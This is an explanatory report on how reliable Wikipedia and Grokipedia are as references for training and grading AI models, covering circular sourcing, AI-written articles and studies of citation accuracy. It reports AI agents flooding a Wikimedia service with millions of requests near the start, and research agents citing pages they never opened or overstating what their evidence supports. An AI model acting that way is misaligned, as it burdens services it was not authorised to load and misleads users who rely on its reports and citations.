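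The agents also tried and failed to misuse a note-taking tool that Wikimedia hosts. They made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of Wikidata's query service in May. The Foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. OpenAI said it was working with the Foundation to analyse the activity, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026).

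None of this is known to have changed what any article says, so a model anchored to Wikipedia probably inherited nothing from it. The time and effort the Foundation needed are more worrying. It did not publicly link the May outage to OpenAI's agents until October. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports the Foundation's concern that agents could make misleading edits on a large scale, which volunteers and security staff would have to find and undo. There are already too few volunteers, and an agent can edit at any hour without tiring.

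### A corpus with one owner

Unlike Croatian Wikipedia, which a group had to take over, Grokipedia has belonged to one company from the start, Elon Musk's xAI. It launched on October 27, 2025, with about 885,000 articles written by xAI's language model, Grok. Musk had called Wikipedia "an extension of legacy media propaganda" and promised that Grokipedia would aim for the truth. Readers can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects.

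Triedman and Mantzarlis (*What did Elon change?*, 2025) downloaded 99.8% of Grokipedia within three days of its launch and compared it with Wikipedia. They found that 56% of its articles carried a notice naming Wikipedia as their source. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, these articles averaged 0.90 against the Wikipedia originals. The others averaged 0.77, although some of them also contained copied passages. An article on an Indian power station reproduced a grammatical slip from Wikipedia, "Commissioned on 1996", without crediting it. A developer who used Grokipedia to check Wikipedia would therefore often be comparing an article with a copy of it.

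Grok had rewritten more of the articles that Wikipedia's editors rate most highly, along with biographies and articles on politics and history. It also changed the sources. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of frequently discussed sources and classify them as reliable, unreliable or, in the worst cases, blacklisted. Triedman and Mantzarlis assessed the sources using this list and a separate set of scores that combines the work of several expert groups.

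| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources Wikipedia calls generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sources Wikipedia calls generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, only for articles without the Wikipedia notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |
| Citations to sites that outside experts scored 0.6 or more out of 1 | 27.4% | 21.3% |

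Part of the ninefold difference in the third row arises because Grokipedia's longer articles have almost twice as many citations, so each has more chances to include a blacklisted source. The blacklisted share of citations was also 3.75 times as high. Together, these two differences would raise 0.6% to about 4.5%, which accounts for most of the increase to 5.5%.

Wikipedia naturally does better by its own editors' list, and Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, though he did the study independently. The outside ratings reduce this concern because they also favor Wikipedia. Neither set of ratings covers most of the sources the two sites cite. Citations to the worst sources were rare, but Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither.

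Studies disagree about how much scholarship Grokipedia uses. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic sites among its 100 most-cited sources, compared with two for Wikipedia. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) classified all the citations in 1,000 articles from each site and found that the academic share was about 2.7 times as high on Wikipedia (the figures imply about 27%, compared with 10% on Grokipedia). The second method is better for the articles it covers, because a top-100 list misses scholarship spread over thousands of journals and publishers. But the Wikipedia articles in the sample averaged 337 citations, far more than an ordinary article, so the result may not hold for obscure subjects.

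A good source doesn't help if it fails to support the claim. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, found that Grokipedia had copied Wikipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist and added that her father died in May 2021, citing a 2017 ranking of Canadian indie rock songs. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes a false claim that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 US election.

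Grokipedia also cited at least 1,050 public conversations with Grok. In one, a user asked the chatbot to "dig up some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium. Grok described its answer as partly speculative, but a claim from it appeared near the start of Verhofstadt's article.

### When the owner stops editing

On a site with one owner, all corrections can stop at once. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, noticed that suggested edits had been waiting for weeks, although Grok had once decided most suggestions within about three minutes. They collected 225,496 suggestions from 34,519 pages and found no decision from the previous three months. More than 13,000 suggestions were waiting, including a request to mention that SpaceX had gone public in June. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages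 from before and after April 24 and found the main text unchanged on every page.

The record of earlier decisions had changed too. An apparent rewrite of the whole encyclopedia on March 14 broke the links between suggestions and their passages. The software then relabelled many accepted suggestions as rejected, even where the articles seemed to include the changes. For the article on the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten accepted edits now appeared as rejected. An auditor using this log would undercount the corrections Grokipedia had accepted.

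Grok resumed checking articles and processing suggestions by the end of September, according to *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), published by the Turkish technology site CHIP Online. It had stopped for about five months. Users on Reddit and X had noticed the interruption earlier, but only the company could restart the process. Wikipedia's editors can also neglect a page for years, as they did with the Châtellerault table, but nobody has to wait for the Wikimedia Foundation to correct it.

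The freeze also affected people who never visited Grokipedia, because AI systems cite it in their answers. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 such citations, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia.

### Accusations of political bias

Musk's complaint that Wikipedia leans left has some support. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that Wikipedia is generally neutral but less so on politics. One of these studies found that articles used somewhat more negative language about public figures on the right than on the left. Others found that the direction of bias in articles on US politics had changed over time, and that articles with more revisions were less biased.

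In April 2025, Ed Martin, then the acting federal prosecutor for Washington, DC, questioned the Wikimedia Foundation's tax-exempt status and accused it of letting foreign actors spread propaganda. In August, Republican leaders of a US House of Representatives committee began investigating organised efforts to bias articles. They asked the Foundation for information identifying editors the Arbitration Committee had disciplined. The Foundation usually replies, as it did to Gizmodo in March 2026, that volunteers make editorial policy in public discussions and that anyone can inspect every edit.

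The Orangemoody case shows that organised manipulation happens, so investigating it is reasonable. But identifying editors could weaken the protection that Evans and colleagues saw in anonymity, since editors who fear exposure may leave disputed subjects to people with less to lose. The Foundation's reply also has a weakness. Croatian Wikipedia's edits were public throughout the nine years, but the critics who read them had no effective place to appeal.

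Grokipedia is a test of whether an encyclopedia with a different owner can be more neutral than Wikipedia. Vlahos and colleagues had Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral rate the neutrality of 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments around the world. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased, mostly in the politician's favour. Grokipedia particularly favoured politicians from economically right-wing parties, while Wikipedia favoured those from socially liberal ones.

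The percentages depend heavily on which model is judging. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of all articles neutral and Claude only 25%. The ranking is more consistent, since all four models found Grokipedia more biased, including Grok itself, though by a small margin. The researchers had based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's own policy. When they removed that definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings were identical. The four models could still share a political leaning, because most leading models tend to be left of centre.

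In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) used a different method to compare Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies of 1,614 US politicians. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that its author supported conservatives and the probability that its author supported liberals. An article's lean was the difference between the two, averaged over its sentences. In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with 53% of Democrats'.

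They then compared these shifts with how 1,022 of the politicians had voted in Congress, on a scale from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In November, the relationship was roughly:

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

The shift is about 0.05 to the left at a score of −0.5, zero at about −0.3, and 0.18 to the right at 0.5. Grokipedia moved the most liberal Democrats left and more moderate ones right, so Democrats as a group hardly moved. Koch and Posztos conclude that it exaggerates political differences rather than favouring one party. They also found no clear extra shift for Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money, but that comparison covered only 58 politicians and could have missed a modest effect.

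Their classifier can't always distinguish an author who supports a position from one who describes it. The clearest example of slant concerns Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, who in 2019 signed a law restricting abortion. Wikipedia reports the signing, while Grokipedia begins its sentence by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability that the author supported conservatives near zero for the first sentence and near one for the second. Both sentences can be true, so a factuality reward based on either encyclopedia could accept both and leave the slant uncorrected.

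## Circular sourcing: when a false claim becomes its own evidence

Someone who doubts a statement in Wikipedia can check it against the source it cites. Yifan did this with the invented silver mine, and GPT-5 caught the mistake about the roads on Pelješac in the same way. This check fails if the source copied the statement from Wikipedia. In circular sourcing, a claim spreads from Wikipedia to outside publications, and editors then cite those publications in Wikipedia as support for it. Randall Munroe called this "citogenesis" in his webcomic xkcd in November 2011.

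### How the loop closes

The loop usually takes four steps:

1. Someone adds a false statement to an article without citing anything.
2. A journalist or author looking for background repeats it, often without mentioning Wikipedia.
3. An editor sees that the statement lacks a citation, searches for one and finds the newspaper or book.
4. The editor adds the citation, and the statement now appears to satisfy Wikipedia's verifiability policy.

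Circular sourcing can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The original false claim could be an honest mistake, and the editor who later adds the citation is trying to do what the policy requires.

The citation then makes the statement harder to remove. In 2009, someone added the wrong release year, 1991, to the article on the Casio F-91W, a digital watch. The BBC repeated the year in 2011. Primary sources repeatedly confirmed that the watch came out in 1989, but editors usually treat the BBC as reliable, so 1991 stayed. They corrected the year only after the television station KSNV reported on the mix-up in 2019, which gave them something to cite.

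Deleting a false statement from Wikipedia may not get rid of it. In 2007, an editor wrote in the article on rabbits that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of them a "fluffle". Another editor removed the claim in 2010, but it returned in 2015 with a source from 2011. Copies of the claim outside Wikipedia had given it a citation it lacked when it first appeared. In 2023, the linguist Ben Zimmer traced the word to the 2007 edit.

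A citation can make an error last much longer. Suppose editors have a 50% chance each year of removing a false statement with no source, but only a 10% chance once it has one. After five years, about 3% of the unsourced statements would remain, compared with 59% of the sourced ones. These rates are invented, but in the hoax study by Kumar and colleagues, the hoaxes that had already lasted longest were the most likely to keep lasting. This may be partly because they had picked up citations.

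### Three sources or one

People trust a claim more when several publications repeat it, which is reasonable if each publication checked it separately. Suppose a publication that investigates a claim prints it 90% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. A reader who starts at even odds should multiply those odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9 for each independent publication that prints the claim.

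A publication that copies the claim without checking would have printed it either way, so it multiplies the odds by 1.

| How three publications got the claim | Odds that it is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each investigated it independently | 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1 | 99.9% |
| One investigated it and two copied that one | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| All three copied an unsourced Wikipedia edit | 1 to 1 | 50% |

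The reader sees three publications in every case and usually can't tell how they got the claim. Even a small chance of copying matters. If there is a 10% chance that all three copied Wikipedia, and a 90% chance that they worked independently, the odds become:

(0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9³) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1³) ≈ 7.5 to 1

That is a probability of about 88%, so the three publications together provide slightly weaker evidence than a single publication that the reader knows to be independent.

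A factuality reward has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues used the open web as the reference, which protects against an error that appears only in Wikipedia. But if the other pages copied the error, the checker finds several passages that agree and cannot detect that they share an origin. Searching more pages helps only if some of them are based on independent research.

### The coati and the toaster

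In July 2008, Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a member of the raccoon family, to say that the animal was also known as a Brazilian aardvark. He had made the name up. About a year later, he searched for the phrase and found it on hundreds of other websites, according to a New Yorker article by Eric Randall quoted in *The Invention Of The Brazilian Aardvark* (Walsh, 2014). Wikipedia's article on the prank, *Brazilian aardvark*, adds that Breves had expected someone to notice the missing citation and that the phrase did not exist online before his edit.

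On June 21, 2010, the Independent, the Daily Express, the Metro and the Daily Telegraph all used the name in stories about exotic animals living wild in Britain. The stories seem to have covered the same study, so all four may have drawn on little more than one announcement and one Wikipedia article. Works from the University of Chicago and the University of Cambridge also used the name. By then, as The Signpost put it, the nickname had become "reliably sourced through circular reporting". Editors removed it after Randall's article appeared in May 2014, almost six years after the edit.

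The coati is a slightly awkward example, because a nickname depends on what people call something. "Brazilian aardvark" is misleading, since aardvarks live in Africa and belong to a different family. But by 2014 repetition had led some people to use the name, so it was partly true that the coati was "also known as" a Brazilian aardvark.

Repeating a false claim doesn't make it true. The BBC's *Alan MacMasters* describes how a lecturer warned a university class on February 6, 2012 not to use Wikipedia as a source, mentioning a friend who had named himself there as the toaster's inventor. A student called Alex then changed the entry to say that another student, his friend Alan MacMasters in the next seat, had invented the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. The Daily Mirror later included MacMasters' toaster in a list of life-changing British inventions.

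In February 2013, Alex wrote a separate article about MacMasters, illustrated with a photo of himself that he had edited to look like a 19th-century portrait. He kept adding claims, including one that MacMasters had helped develop lighting for the London Underground. He told the BBC that when the media picked up his claims, "I would cite them, and they would become fact."

More than a dozen books and a Scottish government website named MacMasters as the inventor. In 2018, he appeared on a Bank of England list of 989 apparently eligible candidates for the new £50 note, though the Bank says it dropped him after extra checks.

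The hoax collapsed because of the photo. In July 2022, Adam, a 15-year-old in Kent, posted on Reddit that it looked edited. He had not yet realised that the inventor was fictional. The post spread to Wikipediocracy, a forum that scrutinises Wikipedia, and editors nominated the article for deletion within 24 hours. In September, more than ten years after Alex's first edit, they redirected the article to a page about hoaxes. Anyone who had checked the article's text against its references could have found plenty of apparent support.

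The BBC found better evidence by asking toaster collectors and museum curators, who pointed to Frank Shailor. In 1909, he submitted a patent for General Electric on what became the first commercially successful electric toaster.

### How common the loops are

No systematic study appears to have measured how often circular sourcing happens. The known cases are anecdotes, and many came to light by luck, because a prankster confessed or a photo was badly edited. A loop that began with an honest mistake about a dull subject is probably more likely to go unnoticed, since there is no prankster to confess.

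The Signpost suggests checking whether a piece of information existed anywhere before it appeared in Wikipedia. Researchers could apply a version of this test to many articles at once by using the edit history to find when each statement was added, then comparing that date with the date of its earliest cited source. If the statement came first, the source may have copied it. For French Wikipedia, Joubert's dataset could supply the dates when statements were added.

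Editors often write something they know to be true and find a source later, so most of the statements that predate their sources would probably not be circular. To confirm a loop, someone would have to find out where the source's author got the claim. The comparison would also miss cases like the fluffle. That statement returned in 2015 with a source from 2011, so the source would appear to have come first unless the software also searched text that editors had deleted.

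### When a model writes the false sentence

A language model can now produce the false statement that starts the loop. Someone pastes the model's text into an article, or publishes it on a news site that an editor later cites in the article. A developer then trains or grades the next model on the article, and that model learns to repeat the claim. Text can pass from one model to the next this way without anyone checking it, whereas in the older loop a journalist or author at least had the chance to question the claim before repeating it.

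Some AI-written text already has citations, so it can avoid the suspicion that an unsourced statement might attract. In an interview that IEEE Spectrum published on October 21, 2026, Ellia Lebleu described how models cite real sources but misstate their contents. Lebleu co-founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, whose volunteers have looked for AI-written text since 2023. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes one of the group's examples, an AI-written passage about the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The German and French works it cited exist but were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism.

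Sage Ross, chief technology officer of Wiki Education, which helps students and academics edit Wikipedia, describes the same weakness in the organisation's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026). Ross says that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to match a particular claim to a particular source. That failure is hard to spot from the article alone.

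AI-written text also enters Wikipedia through the sites it cites. Next, a French news outlet, has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them. If all of these were in the French edition, there would be roughly one for every 90 articles. An editor who uses these sites to confirm a claim may unknowingly be relying on a model's output, though the claim may still be true and some references may date from before a site turned to AI.

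AI can also write the encyclopedia itself. Grokipedia has cited conversations with Grok, and ChatGPT cites Grokipedia, so a guess Grok made in a conversation could reach a ChatGPT user with an encyclopedia cited as its source.

Propagandists and advertisers can use these loops on purpose. Ross points out that imitating Wikipedia's neutral tone once took effort, which discouraged people who wanted to promote a product or a cause. Models have removed that obstacle. Chatbots also pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, according to Wiki Education, so even obscure articles have become targets. An obscure article has few readers to notice a problem, but it may be the only page a chatbot finds on its subject.

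### Counting AI-written articles

Estimates of how much of Wikipedia is AI-written depend on detectors, programs that judge from the text whether a model wrote it. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) used two of them, the commercial GPTZero and the open-source Binoculars. Both flagged markedly more articles written recently than articles written before the release of GPT-3.5. According to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects*, the study estimated that about 5% of some 3,000 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024 were AI-written. Some of these articles promoted businesses or political interests. Others covered harmless topics, and their writers had probably used AI only as a writing aid.

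Brooks and colleagues set the detectors to raise a false alarm on 1% of human-written articles, and described their estimates as lower bounds. If *t* is the share of AI-written articles that a detector catches, the true share is:

AI-written share = (share flagged − 0.01) / (*t* − 0.01)

With 5% flagged, the true share would be about 4% if the detector caught every AI-written article and about 8% if it caught half of them. In the first case, a person would have written roughly one in five of the flagged articles. Nobody can work out the detector's catch rate, *t*, from the flags alone, and it can change whenever developers release a new model.

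*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Wiki Education ran Pangram Labs' detector of AI-generated text on all 3,078 new articles its programmes had produced since 2022. The detector flagged 178 of them, or 5.8%. That figure understates the recent rate, because the total includes articles written before ChatGPT existed. The articles also came from supervised courses, so they may not resemble what other newcomers write.

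Estimates attributed to work with Pangram are higher for later periods, at roughly 20% of new articles in late 2025 and 15% to 16% in early 2026. These percentages mean little without knowing the sample, whether it includes articles that editors had already deleted, the detector's threshold, and how articles only partly written by a model were counted. The apparent fall could also reflect weaker detection. If the true share had stayed at 20% while the detector went from catching every AI-written article to catching 78% of them, the measured share would have dropped to 15.6%.

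The best evidence for Pangram's accuracy is that it flagged none of the student work from before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, when hardly any could have been AI-written. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of texts, since zero false alarms in 300 texts would still be compatible with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Old Wikipedia text may also be easier for the detector than new human writing, especially if Pangram trained on it or if people have begun to write like chatbots.

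Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, said that every flagged passage from his courses failed Wikipedia's verifiability standard in some way. However, he did not describe checking unflagged passages as closely. Bayer used GPT-5 to check featured articles and found errors in most of them, so a determined reader would probably also find unsupported claims in many passages that students wrote themselves.

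Pangram sells AI-detection software, so it benefits if people believe that AI text is widespread and that software can find it. Its chief executive, Max Spero, sat on the panel at which Ross described the test. But Ross works for Wiki Education, which ran the test on its own students' articles, so the result is more credible than a company's claim about its own product. A trial by researchers independent of both organisations, using recent texts of known authorship, would be stronger evidence.

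Whitney Lew James teaches first-year writing at the University of Notre Dame, where her students edited Wikipedia articles. She found that some of the text Pangram flagged in their work was AI-written text that had been in the articles before the students began editing.

### The rule of March 2026

The English Wikipedia restricted AI-written text in stages. A guideline of November 24, 2025, quoted in Willison (2025), disallowed using language models to generate new articles from scratch but did not cover additions to existing articles. In March 2026, editors adopted a much broader guideline on writing articles with large language models. It prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, because the resulting text often violates the site's core policies. Wikipedia's page on large language models describes this rule as a "near-blanket ban".

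The rule has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing and accept some after checking them, provided the model adds no content of its own. The reason for the caution, quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), is that a model can change a sentence's meaning so that the cited sources no longer support it. Editors may also use a model to translate an article from another language edition into English if they follow separate guidance, according to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia bans use of AI generated content*. Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles* notes that translators need to be fluent enough for the task.

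The translation exception allows another kind of circular support. If an editor had faithfully translated one of Zhemao's articles on Russian history, the same story would have appeared in two language editions. A reader comparing them might have taken the second as confirmation of the first. Knowing both languages would not have helped the reader spot the problem, because the translation would have been accurate.

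Enforcement is difficult because some people naturally write like chatbots. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that editors should therefore not reject text for its style alone, but should check whether it complies with the core policies and look at the author's other recent edits.

In the clearest cases, administrators can delete an article without the usual discussion, under a policy described in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*. The accepted signs include leftover chatbot replies and references to works that do not exist, as 林 explains. Editors first have to rule out innocent causes such as typing errors and dead links. Neither one faulty citation nor a detector's score, however high, is enough. This protects human authors from false alarms, but an AI-written article with no obvious traces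 has to go through the slower process.

Since September 24, 2026, the English Wikipedia's visual editor has also warned people by default when they paste longer passages from certain chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They can remove the text, or keep it and give a reason. The editor recognises the text by information copied along with it, so it can't identify AI-written text without that information. It also doesn't check whether the sources support the text's claims.

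According to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026), the ban is meant to protect a "purely human-written corpus". That would help developers who want training text free of other models' mistakes. It would not have kept out the false claims about the Brazilian aardvark or the inventor of the toaster, since people wrote both.

No published study appears to have measured whether the rule has reduced AI-written text. The apparent fall from late 2025 to early 2026 is weak evidence, because much of it may have happened before March, and the narrower guideline was already in force. Fewer flags after the ban could also mean that people were hiding their use of AI more carefully.

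A better test would not use detectors. Researchers could take random samples of statements added before and after March 2026, open the cited sources and count how many of the statements they support. They could do the same for the Korean Wikipedia, where many editors use an AI tool for translating and drafting. If the share of supported statements rose on the English Wikipedia but not on the Korean one, the rule would be a plausible cause. If a statement was on Wikipedia before its source was published, they would also need to find out where the source's author got it.

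## Tests of ways to rely less on one set of editors

Delaying a snapshot gives Wikipedia's editors more time to fix their mistakes, but the model's users still depend on those editors alone. Four other designs change whom users have to trust. The answers in the table are invented.

| Design | Possible answer about Châtellerault | Whom the user trusts |
|---|---|---|
| The model names its source | "Wikipedia's table gave 1492 on November 1, 2024" | The model to report the table correctly, and the editors for the date |
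| The model compares several sources | "Wikipedia's table gives 1492, but a family history gives 1515" | The sources' authors to have worked independently |
| Training rewards what the model already knows | "1515" | Whoever wrote the model's training text |
| Experts review a smaller corpus | "The reviewed works do not cover this" | A few named specialists |

### Naming the source

Wikipedia's table wrongly gives 1492 as the start of the dukedom, but a model that attributes the date to the table still makes a true statement. Attribution replaces a claim about the world with a claim about a text, which a reader can check without knowing any French history. The link should lead to a dated version, because an editor may later correct the live page and make an accurate citation look invented. But a user who wants to know when the dukedom began still needs the editors to be right.

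*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind. Its 280-billion-parameter model, GopherCite, answered questions from pages it found through Google and supported each answer with a quotation. The software allowed only quotations that matched the page word for word. Human raters found the answer plausible and the quotation sufficient for 80% of factual questions and 67% of requests for explanations. When the model declined to answer the one-third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

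An exact quotation can still mislead. GopherCite wrote its answer before the quotation, so the quotation might not be the reason for the answer. On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, the model sometimes supported false answers with real quotations.

More recent systems usually cite whole pages, and the pages often don't support the claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions and fetched the pages they cited. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the share of cited claims that the pages supported ranged, for these models, from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 lowered this share from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

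These scores may be too harsh, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On a third benchmark, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 31% of AI assistants' answers about news had missing, misleading or incorrect attributions.

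One likely cause is that models cite pages they haven't opened. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. Luna worked mostly from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters. Models also leave out pages that support their claims. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that some claims were supported only by pages the system had retrieved but not cited.

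### Whether readers follow the links

A correct citation exposes an error only if somebody reads the source and knows enough to doubt it. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing records of 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on a link inside it in 1% of visits.

People report checking far more often. In a survey of 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time (Warren, Eser and colleagues, *When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). Both results can be right, because someone who checks one answer in fifty would count as verifying some of the time. Many also check by searching elsewhere, which Pew would not have counted as a click on a cited source.

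Even people who are trying to judge accuracy may ignore the references. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess answers from nine AI systems. The click rate on references was highest for ChatGPT, at about 12%, yet the students rated their satisfaction with most of the systems above 4 out of 5 on average. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the low click rate in Pew's data does not come only from people who had no reason to check.

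Links also make answers more persuasive. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 4,927 US adults in which adding references increased trust in AI search results by the same amount whether or not the references were valid. A citation could therefore make readers more confident in a wrong date without making them more likely to discover the mistake.

One careful reader can still help everyone else by reporting or correcting an error. If 1% of readers open the source, about 100 will do so when 10,000 people see an answer, but when only 20 people see it, there is an 18% chance that anyone will. Attribution therefore works best for popular subjects, which already have the most editors watching them, and worst for obscure ones like the dukes of Châtellerault.

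Showing the relevant passage beside the answer would make checking easier, and people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred this to a link alone. A model's own explanation is a poor substitute. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checking data extracted by an AI system were less likely to notice its errors if they received such explanations.

Attribution is harder for facts that a model learned in training, because developers normally don't record where each statement in the training text came from. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023) proposed in an opinion piece, *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?*, that models cite the training text that supports their answers, but they did not build such a model. For now, a developer who wants dated links generally has to use retrieval, which makes answers slower and longer. An accurate citation also doesn't stop a model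 from repeating a false statement in its source.

### Comparing several sources

Two sources are independent if an error in one doesn't make the same error more likely in the other. A historian who had read the 1515 grant would be independent of Wikipedia's table. Two reference books that relied on that historian would be independent of Wikipedia but not of each other.

Suppose two independent sources are each wrong on 5% of questions:

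- Both are right on 0.95² = 90.25%.
- Exactly one is right on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%.
- Both are wrong on 0.05² = 0.25%.

A model that answered only when the sources agreed would be wrong in at most 0.28% of its answers (0.25/90.5), instead of 5%, but it would decline almost a tenth of the questions.

The model also has to notice when its sources disagree and tell the user. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 253 questions built from real contradictions in Wikipedia. For one question, the two passages differed on whether two or three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse. A fully correct answer had to give both numbers without favouring either.

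On the 48 questions that people graded by hand, the best model, Llama-3-70B, was fully correct only 10.4% of the time. Most of its other answers gave only one side or favored one. When prompted to watch for contradictions, it scored 43.8%, but most of the improvement came from obvious conflicts. It scored only 17.6% on conflicts that required some reasoning, such as subtracting the dead from the number aboard the *Lusitania* to find how many survived.

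Those models are now old, and later researchers have changed the task in two ways. Hou and colleagues had supplied both passages, but Semnani and colleagues made software search the whole encyclopedia for contradictions. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) examined longer answers. Its method splits an answer into atomic claims and compares each claim with each document separately. An ordinary checker may accept a claim as soon as one document supports it. In one of the paper's examples, such a checker would have given an answer a perfect score even though four of its six claims also had evidence against them.

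Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B on 100 questions with conflicting evidence. Between 51% and 54% of the models' claims were supported by some documents and opposed by others. Asking for a balanced answer hardly helped. With the most emphatic instruction, the share fell from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4-Mini and rose from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen.

Many of these questions were matters of opinion, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. The documents opposing a claim were also usually a minority, so an answer could reasonably follow the majority. A better answer would still mention the disagreement, and the method allows for this by counting a document as support even if it backs only part of a qualified claim.

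Research agents, which write reports from many web pages, have a similar weakness that Singha Roy and colleagues call "smoothing". An agent smooths a claim when it states a conclusion more strongly or broadly than its cited evidence supports. On 65 research questions, a judging model flagged material smoothing in 27% of the main claims by OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6, 52% of those by Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% of those by Gemini Deep Research. In a smaller sample, a human annotator agreed with only 62% of these flags, so the true rates are probably lower.

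Singha Roy and colleagues gave two agents, Luna and Sonnet 5, the full text of the documents the agents had cited and told them to match their conclusions to the evidence. The share of materially smoothed claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone had nearly as large an effect. The reports became 30% to 40% longer, and the agents had to process far more text.

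Adding sources therefore takes more time, leaves more questions unsettled, and raises the chance of including a false document. Singha Roy and colleagues cite research in which a single misleading document led agents to false conclusions. None of these tests measured whether models give less weight to a source that copied another, so a model might report three copies of a Wikipedia error as three sources that agree.

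### Rewarding what the model already knows

A developer can also try to train a model to express its existing knowledge more reliably, without looking anything up during training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, call their version KLCF. They prepare the reward in advance:

1. The original model answers each question eight times, and software splits the answers into atomic claims.
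2. A checker compares each claim with a Wikipedia snapshot from July 2025 and labels it supported, refuted or undecided.
3. The supported claims become a checklist of facts that the model can already state.
4. A small scoring model learns from the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a new claim is true, without searching for evidence.

During training, an answer earns points for covering the checklist, for not contradicting it, and for making claims that the small model considers true. In the version that worked best, the factual part of the reward was:

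reward = ¼ × recall + ¼ × precision + ½ × truthfulness

If a checklist has ten facts, and an answer states six correctly, contradicts one and omits three, recall is 6/10 and precision is 6/7. With an average truthfulness score of 0.8 for the claims, the reward is about 0.76. Smaller terms cover format, length and general quality. The recall term discourages the short, cautious answers that some other factuality rewards encourage.

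The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. FActScore measures the share of an answer's atomic facts that a checker finds supported. The other two columns come from LongFact, a test of long answers. Higher recall means more correct detail.

| Training | FActScore | LongFact recall | LongFact precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 0.614 | 0.685 |
| Model judges its own claims | 52.0% | 0.232 | 0.718 |
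| FActScore used as the reward | 54.8% | 0.634 | 0.690 |
| KLCF | 61.2% | 0.776 | 0.704 |
| KLCF's truthfulness score alone | 69.6% | 0.633 | 0.793 |

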